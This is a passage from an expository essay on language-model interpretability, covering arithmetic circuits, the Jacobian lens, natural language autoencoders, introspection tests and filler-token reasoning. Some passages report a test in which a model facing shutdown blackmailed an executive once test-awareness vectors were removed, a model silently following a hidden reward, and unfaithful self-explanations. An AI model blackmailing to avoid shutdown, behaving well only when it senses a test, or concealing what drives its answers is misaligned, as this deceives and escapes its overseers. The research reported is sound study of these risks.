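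At least one bracket on the right must also be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means no feature can detect all and only the pairs that add up to 5 directly from the two numbers. The model needs an intermediate step, and Haiku uses a set of features for particular pairs of last digits.

The feature for endings in 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a list of references, Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The original feature's effect fits what the feature is about, so it is a good candidate for a reason in the sense used earlier.

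Haiku's process differs from column addition, but the concepts it uses, a number's last digit and its rough size, are familiar to anyone who can add. The standard for a correct answer is also the same, as it is throughout arithmetic.

### Haiku's explanation and skilled mental arithmetic

The researchers then asked Haiku how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The explanation describes a correct way to do the sum, but not the one the model used, so it is unfaithful.

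Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever weight changes improved its predictions. Its explanations may therefore not match how it does the sums. This is one exchange with one small model, so it doesn't show how often models misdescribe themselves.

People might not describe their own methods much better than language models do. Someone practised at mental arithmetic may sense that 36 + 59 is in the nineties before working out the last digit. They may also reject 94 for its last digit and 125 for its size without redoing the sum. In 1998 the psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern studied children solving problems like 18 + 5 − 5. Most started answering too quickly to have done the arithmetic, but still said they had added and subtracted, and described the shortcut only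 later.

Haiku's method clearly differs from the one taught in school, but less clearly from what skilled people do. A real difference is that a person can decide to add in columns, do so, and then report it correctly. Haiku would probably have to write the steps down before answering to do the same.

### Numbers on a helix

Other researchers had studied arithmetic in open models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps, one that finds the models use an algorithm and another that finds they use a collection of rules of thumb.

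Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, belong to the first camp. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, which answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of sums of two numbers below 100 correctly. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size, along a straight line, and partly by its position on four circles. These repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and one circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase on which each step is both higher and further round. In symbols, the number a has the coordinates

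a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

with a cosine and a sine for each of the four values of T. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models add by rotating these circles, much as the small networks do:

| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
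| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The last circle alone would identify the answer, but as in the small networks, the others help separate it from its neighbours. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this redundancy is why the model uses circles. When they added numbers along a single straight line through GPT-J's number representations, fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 were correct, although the line fitted the representations almost perfectly. GPT-J itself got more than 80% of these sums right.

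To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then restored the internal state it has when that number is right. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Restoring only the helix's nine coordinates raised it by 7.21, while restoring a general-purpose summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. So the helix captures most of what the model needs for addition. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so it isn't a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

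The evidence for the rotation is weaker. The researchers found helices for the two numbers in earlier layers and a helix for the sum in later ones, but could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines in between. The sum's helix also had less influence in Llama than in the other models, and the researchers suspect Llama uses additional methods.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. About 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for correct arithmetic. Many of these followed a simple rule. For example, one neuron in Llama was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore contributed a little to the right answer, 158. A matching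 program assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models combine many unrelated heuristics, rather than memorising the answers or using a robust algorithm. For 36 + 59, three heuristics could be enough. If one neuron makes results in the nineties more likely, another makes odd results more likely, and a third does the same for multiples of 5, the only result that all three make more likely is 95.

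But the first two circles in the table represent "odd" and "multiple of 5". A neuron that favours odd results looks like an isolated rule when we study it alone, and like part of a circle when we study it with other neurons. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from describing the same activity at different scales.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found this kind of organisation in Llama 3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in one layer that divide into clusters, each computing the sum for a circle of a particular period. The model uses the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of its internal state into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes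 114.

This was surprising because Llama also represents the months in a circle, and rotating that circle by six months would have given the answer directly. The circle of months appeared at the answer's position only several layers after the addition. A network trained only to add modulo 12 would probably have learned a circle with 12 points. Llama instead uses circles suited to decimal numbers, presumably because people write numbers in decimal.

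Neither of the original descriptions is complete. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku for numbers beginning with particular digits, such as 95, that do not fit the helix. They also found that the heuristics build on one another, so they suggest calling them a "graph of heuristics" rather than a "bag". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) similarly describes an "interacting plurality" of mechanisms where a single label suggests only one.

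Researchers still disagree about how far the method generalises. Unlike column addition, a set of rules for numbers below 1,000 may fail beyond that range. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that Llama's shared machinery is a reason to trust the model on new sums, provided that the machinery still controls the answer. Feucht and colleagues show why this condition matters. When asked which month is twenty months after October, Llama gave the wrong month, although its internal state often contained the right sum, 30.

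The models' mistakes also help distinguish these methods from column addition. When GPT-J got a sum wrong, its answer was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. A person who forgot to carry would also be 10 too low, but only when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's answers were not significantly more likely to be 10 too low on such sums. GPT-J seems to get the last digit right and the size wrong, as one would expect if it combines a last digit with an estimate of the size.

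### From Dallas to Austin

Other computations look more familiar. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of two routes from Dallas to Austin in the graph. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A direct connection also runs from Dallas to Austin. To test the route through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features taken from the same question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain.

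*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar circuit in Llama 3.1-8B, found using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. Small groups of neurons encoded the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer. This makes it less likely that the step through Texas was an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder.

A person could reach Austin by the same steps, and one who knew Texas well might also have a shortcut. The process therefore looks similar at this level of description, although a person may be aware of thinking of Texas. The concepts are also familiar, though less tidy than their labels suggest. One of the Texas features, for instance, responds to text about the state's law and government. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for a feature that was active whenever Haiku was about to write "during", but found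 none active on all twelve of their test prompts. This could be because the model divides up its uses of the word more finely than people do, or because of the method, since larger transcoders tend to produce more specific features.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

When asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. This suggests that Haiku did not leave the rhyme until the end of the line, as it might have done since it writes one token at a time.

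When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The same features also influenced earlier words, such as the "like" that introduced a comparison with a rabbit. In a sample of 25 other poems, the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new ending didn't rhyme, but the rest of the line led up to it naturally.

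Many people write couplets by choosing a rhyme and working towards it, so the process has a clear human counterpart. The concepts and standards are also familiar, since the line has to rhyme and make sense. But unlike a poet, who can go back and change the first line, Haiku can't revise a token it has already written. It is also unclear how often the model plans this way, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder missed some of the features.

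### Knowing when a line is full

Much of the text that models learn from, such as old emails and computer code, has lines of limited width. To predict where a line breaks, a model has to compute the remaining room from tokens, because it cannot see the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, studied how Haiku makes this computation.

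Suppose each line holds 50 characters and the current one has 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens in the line, compares the total with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit in the remaining space.

The model represents the character count with ten features that respond to overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. The combination of active features gives the position in the line. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a curve that twists through six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between giving every count its own direction, which would take up too much of the residual stream, and placing the counts along a straight line, which would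 not separate them well enough.

The model compares two such curves, one for the current count and one for the line width. Attention scores are highest when two vectors point in similar directions. An attention component rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other when, say, about ten characters remain. Several components do this for different distances, and together they give a more precise estimate of the space left. The model then represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. On a graph of these two quantities, a straight line would separate the words that fit from those that don't.

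Gurnee and colleagues tested the first part of this account by removing the six dimensions that hold the count. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. When they substituted a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the counting.

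The case also shows that a linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model does not store it along a straight line. The model stored the character count along a curve, yet a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count.

People writing a birthday card don't count characters or rotate curves, because they can see when they are running out of room. Haiku's process differs largely because it lacks sight. But a typesetter would recognise the quantities it uses and apply the same standard, that the word has to fit. The curve may also have parallels in biology. Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten features to place cells, neurons in animals' brains that respond when the animal is in a particular location. The ranges of Haiku's features also widen as the count grows, as often happens when animals perceive numbers. People may represent some quantities in similar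 ways without being aware of it.

It is not clear how common such curves are in language models. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for them in three open models, on tasks such as tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found similar curves when a model could compute the quantity from the tokens themselves. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract it from the text's meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Gurnee and colleagues could average the activations by character count because they already knew which quantity to look for. They note that this approach becomes difficult for concepts that researchers cannot reduce to a known number.

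## Translating internal states into words

Researchers who don't know in advance which quantity to look for can use the model's own vocabulary. A language model already turns its final vector into scores for words, so researchers have looked for ways to turn its earlier vectors into words too. Words are much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of features. But they can be misleading, because a method that can only produce words will describe every internal state in familiar terms, even when the state is unfamiliar.

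### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens, the simplest method for translating internal states into words, takes a vector from a middle layer and scores words as if the vector had come from the last layer. It becomes unreliable in earlier layers, which arrange information differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) corrects for this difference with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

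A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. It records how much each number in one vector changes when a number in another vector changes slightly. A small change to the residual stream at one layer and position spreads through the layers above, and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. The J-lens uses the average of this effect:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t. The average covers a thousand passages of ordinary text, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h from layer l, the researchers multiply it by J(l) and then apply the model's usual final steps:

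lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(l) × h))

The function norm rescales the vector, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula given earlier.

Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its effects in any one prompt. Suppose a direction in the activations represents spiders. In a prompt about legs, strengthening it might raise the score of "spider" by 1 and the score of "eight" by 2. In nine other prompts, about webs, phobias or films, it might raise "spider" by 1 but leave "eight" unchanged. The average increases are 1 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight", so the lens labels the direction "spider".

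The output is a ranked list of tokens. Tokens near the top are those the activation tends to make the model say at some point, on average across many contexts, though the model may never say them in this conversation. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Gurnee and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the lists from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers give the next token. The lists from the layers in between often contain words for things that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, the lists contained "nine" and, some layers later, "seven".

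An older method, the tuned lens, predicts the model's final output better than the J-lens does, but it tends to miss such intermediate steps because researchers train it to make that prediction. For one question whose answer was "red", the J-lens lists went from "color" to "Mars" to "red", while the tuned lens gave "red" from the start of the middle layers.

### Swapping silent steps

Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing any steps. In the J-lens lists, 21 reaches the top first, 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end. A person would probably write down the same numbers in the same order. But the lens shows only the result of each step, not how the model computes it. "21" would appear in such a list whether the model used separate paths for the size and last digit of the sum, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, or a set of rotating circles. So even when a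 model's intermediate results match a person's, it may compute them differently.

A word might also appear in the lists without affecting the answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each of two lens vectors an activation contained, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps changed the answer to match the swapped-in word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

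Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the vector for "spider" just contained a little of "eight", swapping the animals would change the answer directly, and both swaps should work at the same depth.

The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Sonnet 4.5 gave China's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and number words, the correct new answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. Swaps between number words worked least well, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens vector for "seven" doesn't match the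 representation the model computes with. The helices that other researchers found in open models make the second explanation plausible.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses to these results from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. One of the researchers, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swapping the English word behind a foreign-language answer worked. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because of mistakes in repeating them. On questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so those questions don't show that Qwen reasons in two steps. Nanda is still persuaded that models keep intermediate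 results in some shared format, and finds the multi-step arithmetic in Claude particularly convincing.

The lens also picks up judgments that a model doesn't state. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists before the model had written anything. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but when Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for such words, it did so in 13. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda's less interesting explanation is that removing the vectors merely stopped the model from writing that the scenario was a test, which changed what it wrote next.

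### What works without the J-space

At any position, only about 25 lens vectors are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding up a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25. To suppress it, they removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position in a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was likely to write next, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words.

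The strongest version of this intervention reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The model also did worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at decoding ciphers, completing analogies, translating, summarising and writing sonnets. But it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, and judging whether reviews were positive or sentences were grammatical. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning, presumably because the text held results that would otherwise have had to stay in the J-space.

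Gurnee and colleagues describe the abilities that survive as automatic and those that suffer as flexible. The distinction is useful but not very sharp. For example, accuracy on trivia questions fell considerably, but Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Multiple-choice questions may survive because the model only has to recognise the fact. The researchers admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest defining "automatic" for language models as not depending on it. That would make it true by definition that automatic tasks survive.

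Experiments that hold the information constant and vary only the task are more convincing. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

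The researchers found the same division when the model had to break lines at the right width. When it was only continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked it how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model had been using the count even when it didn't show up in the lists, as the earlier study of Haiku's curves would lead one to expect.

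### Most activity lies outside it

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. The features outside it are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, but most of the model's representation of each concept is also outside it. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activations when someone asked about a concept such as France, then subtracted the average activations for other concepts. The J-space accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation in the resulting vector.

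The J-space part, though small, has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport or an animal and then name it. When the researchers swapped only the J-space part of two concepts, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. When they swapped concepts in hidden intermediate steps of reasoning, the new answer came first 61% of the time for the J-space part and 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space.

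The result for reports follows partly from the method, which selects directions by their effect on words. Patrick Butlin and his co-authors at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, make this point more broadly in the external commentary. They would expect a method that selects influential directions to find ones with many effects, even if each direction produced them in a different way. The result for reasoning is more surprising, because nothing in the method guarantees that a model will use the word "spider" to count legs.

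It is still unclear what the other 93% of a concept does. Some of it may be specific knowledge that a one-word label leaves out, or information that matters only for tasks nobody tested. The experiments show that this part has little effect on the few kinds of answer tested, but they don't show that it resembles anything in human thought.

### A comparison with conscious access

The word "workspace" comes from the global workspace theory of the human brain. According to this theory, many specialised systems work in parallel without our awareness, and we become conscious of a piece of information when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it for a new purpose. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see several parallels with the J-space. The J-space holds what the model can report, it has limited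 capacity, many parts of the network read from it, and routine processing goes on without it.

They also proposed tests from human psychology. In one that Gurnee and colleagues adapted, the model reads about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and must name any country except the one implied. Removing the vector for France from the earlier layers of the J-space made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, though it could still name France when asked to. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex holds back a habitual response.

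Other parallels with people are weaker. When the model was told not to think about something, the concept appeared in its J-space more often than when nobody had mentioned it, much as people told not to think of a white bear think of one anyway. But mentioning the concept without that instruction had about the same effect, so the model may only have been responding to the word.

Dehaene and Naccache initially objected that nobody had shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing way information enters the human workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model artificial mixtures of two words, such as the names of two countries. In early layers, the activations shifted gradually as the mixture changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, where J-lens lists also become readable, the activations jumped from one country to the other. Capacity is harder to compare because the 25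 active vectors often describe a single idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache put the human figure at three or four.

Larger differences remain between the brain and a transformer. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity that continue without any input, while a transformer passes information up through its layers once per token. The model has no body, and a conversation does not change its weights. It can also access every earlier token, so it has less need to keep information active. Butlin and his co-authors accept that some representations are more accessible than others, but are not yet convinced that these form one unified stream, as they would in a workspace.

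Dehaene and Naccache believe that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, so on their view these results bear directly on whether Claude is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues "take no position" on how this kind of access relates to experience, and Anthropic writes that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything. As for reasoning, the parallel suggests that people and models may both divide their processing into a small accessible part and a much larger inaccessible one, but it reveals very little about what happens in the larger part.

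### Descriptions in whole sentences

A list of tokens can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Anthropic explains that this step is needed because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so a description of it can't be checked directly.

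The researchers score the result by comparing it with the simplest possible guess:

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of always guessing the average activation)

The errors are average squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. Before the main training, both copies learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, and the final scores are between 0.6 and 0.8.

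This reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the verbalizer could in principle develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

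Editing the descriptions can also change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed the carrot couplet from the Haiku study, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, about half of its couplets ended differently, usually in "mouse" or "house".

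In a more informative test, a prompt asked for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's text did. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in that text made the model give odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't name any number. The text had evidently captured something the model was using to choose.

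### How often the descriptions are wrong

The same descriptions contain many false claims about the input. For the carrot couplet, the verbalizer quoted an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of such claims "substantial", and it stayed roughly the same throughout training, so optimising the reconstruction score did not reduce it.

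The verbalizer's claims about general themes were more often right than its claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, it correctly identified the subject but named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more often right than those that appeared once. The researchers can check such claims against the text, but they can't do this for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, which might be more or less reliable.

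Activation oracles, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, answer questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. Researchers train them on questions whose answers are known from the text that produced the activation, such as what instruction the model had received. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that training the oracles to reconstruct the surrounding text improves their answers. They caution that researchers can train oracles only where they already know what the activation contains, and must hope that the skill carries over to other activations.

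How often an oracle invents an answer depends heavily on the question. An oracle asked which city a text mentions may name one even if the activation doesn't contain a city, because the question presupposes one. Accuracy on questions with known answers is therefore only limited evidence that an oracle's answers about a model's intentions are correct. The J-lens applies a fixed calculation and has no second language model to fill in details, so it has less room to invent, but Nanda still expects it to produce many false positives.

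### Asking the model itself

Researchers can also ask the model directly what is going on inside it, without using a translator. Usually they can't tell whether the answer is right, because the model could be making a plausible guess from the conversation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by adding the vector for a known concept to a model's activations. He then told the model that someone might have done this and asked whether it noticed anything.

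With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been planted. The low false-alarm rate matters as much as the hit rate, since a model that always reported a concept would score well on detection alone. The result shows that such reports can depend on the model's internal state, though the model usually missed the planted concept.

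Gurnee and colleagues used a variation of this test in 2026. They began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought. With nothing planted, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they planted a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", the model named it in 54% of trials at a typical strength. This fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of attention components that best carry J-space content between positions. These figures aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, because the model didn't have to decide whether a thought had been planted.

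The part of a planted concept outside the J-space produced few reports, even at several times the strength. So a model may be able to name a concept in its J-space without having access to how it uses that concept. That would fit Haiku's mistaken explanation of how it added 36 and 59. People make similar mistakes. Dehaene and Naccache mention experiments in which people confidently explain choices they never made.

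### What vocabulary leaves out

All of these methods answer in words, so finding human words in their output is not evidence that a model's concepts are human. The J-lens is the most limited because it can only return single tokens. For "photosynthesis", it can give at best the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this by computing vectors for about 12,700 whole words from passages where each word would come next, but they had to choose the words in advance.

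Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. Nanda and two students found that on puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry, the lens returned phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". When they pushed the activations away from these phrases, the model missed the joke more often. When told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, for example, it praised the egg's nutritional value. The finding is preliminary, since removing the phrases had little effect. But if it holds, the model has a state for working out what an ambiguous sentence means, and the lens could show it only because Qwen has single tokens for these phrases. An English model might have the same state without the lens revealing it.

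The researchers can't make sense of some J-lens lists. These could be noise, familiar concepts that take several tokens to name, or content that people don't recognise. Only the last would suggest a concept that people lack, but the lens can't be used to distinguish the three.

Whole sentences are less restrictive than single words. English has no single word for the lighter of the two Russian blues, but a sentence can explain which shades the Russian word covers. A natural language autoencoder could describe an unfamiliar distinction in this way if familiar words could express it. Otherwise, the verbalizer would need to coin a term, and the evidence against a private code suggests that it doesn't do this much. Training also discourages new terms, because it starts from ordinary summaries and penalises departures from them. This keeps the descriptions readable but makes them less likely to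 express anything new.

Reconstruction scores help a little. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, which could include an unnamed distinction, but also noise, details the verbalizer omitted, and reconstructor errors. The other 70% isn't necessarily in the words either. The reconstructor is a copy of a language model and can fill in what usually accompanies a topic, just as an artist asked to draw "a robin on a branch" will include the beak. If the model's activations for Korean history always contained some state that people have no word for, the reconstructor could learn to add it whenever a description mentioned Korean history. This would raise the score even though readers couldn't learn from the description that the state existed.

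The score also weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, which is a poor guide to its importance. The J-space makes up less than a tenth of the variation but controls much of what the model can report. A description could miss something equally small and influential and still score well. Researchers could check for this by subtracting the reconstruction from the original activation and testing whether the remainder changes the model's answers. If it does, the description left out something the model uses, but researchers would still have to work out whether that was a new concept or an ordinary one the verbalizer omitted.

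## Experiments on written reasoning, and reasoning that is never written

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. This text can be part of its calculation or a report on it, so reading the text may not replace translating the model's activations. When someone divides 7,392 by 16 on paper, the digits they write are part of the calculation, because most people couldn't finish without them. If they add "I worked from left to right", that is a report, which could be false even if the answer is right. Researchers test whether a model's text is part of its calculation by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. To test it as a report, they check whether it mentions something known to have influenced the answer.

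### Dots in place of words

The most drastic way to alter written reasoning is to remove its meaning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million weights to use rows of dots. Its main task was to say whether a list contained three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. The list 14, 52, 38, 44 does, because the first digits of 14, 52 and 44 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% of the time when a row of dots came before the answer.

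Each dot gives the model another position at which to compute. One position can add 14 and 52 while the next adds 14 and 38, and a later layer can check whether a third number completes a pair. The sums don't depend on each other, so the model can compute them in parallel. But dots can't help when each step in a long series needs the result of the one before, because a dot doesn't carry a result back to the first layer.

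This was hard for the model to learn, but it succeeded when half of its training examples had the sums of pairs written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than without them. Training on worked solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use dots either. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, also did no better with dots.

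Some larger models now gain from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 (671 billion weights) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). When the task was adding two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, letting Kimi count to 50 before answering raised its accuracy from 27% to 36%. On chains of simple equations, meaningless filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained a little on a spelling task but nothing on addition.

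The logit lens showed some of what the models computed over the dots. If a question adds the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, one would expect 74 at the first few dots, 6 at later ones, and 80 in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got such a question wrong, the lens usually showed both facts but not the sum. To check that the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues copied what attention reads from the dots in one question into another question. When the two questions added the same number to different facts, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the second, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time.

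A person might take these steps, as with the silent steps seen with the Jacobian lens, but the researchers had chosen tasks whose intermediate results have names. When DeepSeek wrote out its work on the equations, each result appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots instead of written work, the results appeared in order from earlier to later layers, as they do when the model answers at once, but were spread over more positions.

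### Training on the wrong traces

Subbarao Kambhampati's group asked whether text that looks like reasoning has to be about the problem being solved. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million weights from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before each path, the training text gave a trace, which listed the steps of a standard search algorithm called A*. A* scores each cell by adding the steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it explores the cell with the lowest score next. For example, a cell three steps from the start, with the goal four columns and two rows away, scores 3 + 6 = 9. Because these rules are exact, a program can check every line of a trace.

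The researchers trained another model on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. They also trained one on paths alone. The table shows how often each model found a valid path:

| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Similar, with more short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
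| Long corridors, few branches | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Open caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The swapped model never wrote a valid trace before a correct path. Even the model trained on correct traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid trace. In a separate test on longer problems, almost half of its correct paths followed invalid traces. Reinforcement learning on outcomes didn't reliably make traces more valid. In a model trained on another kind of maze, it raised accuracy from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

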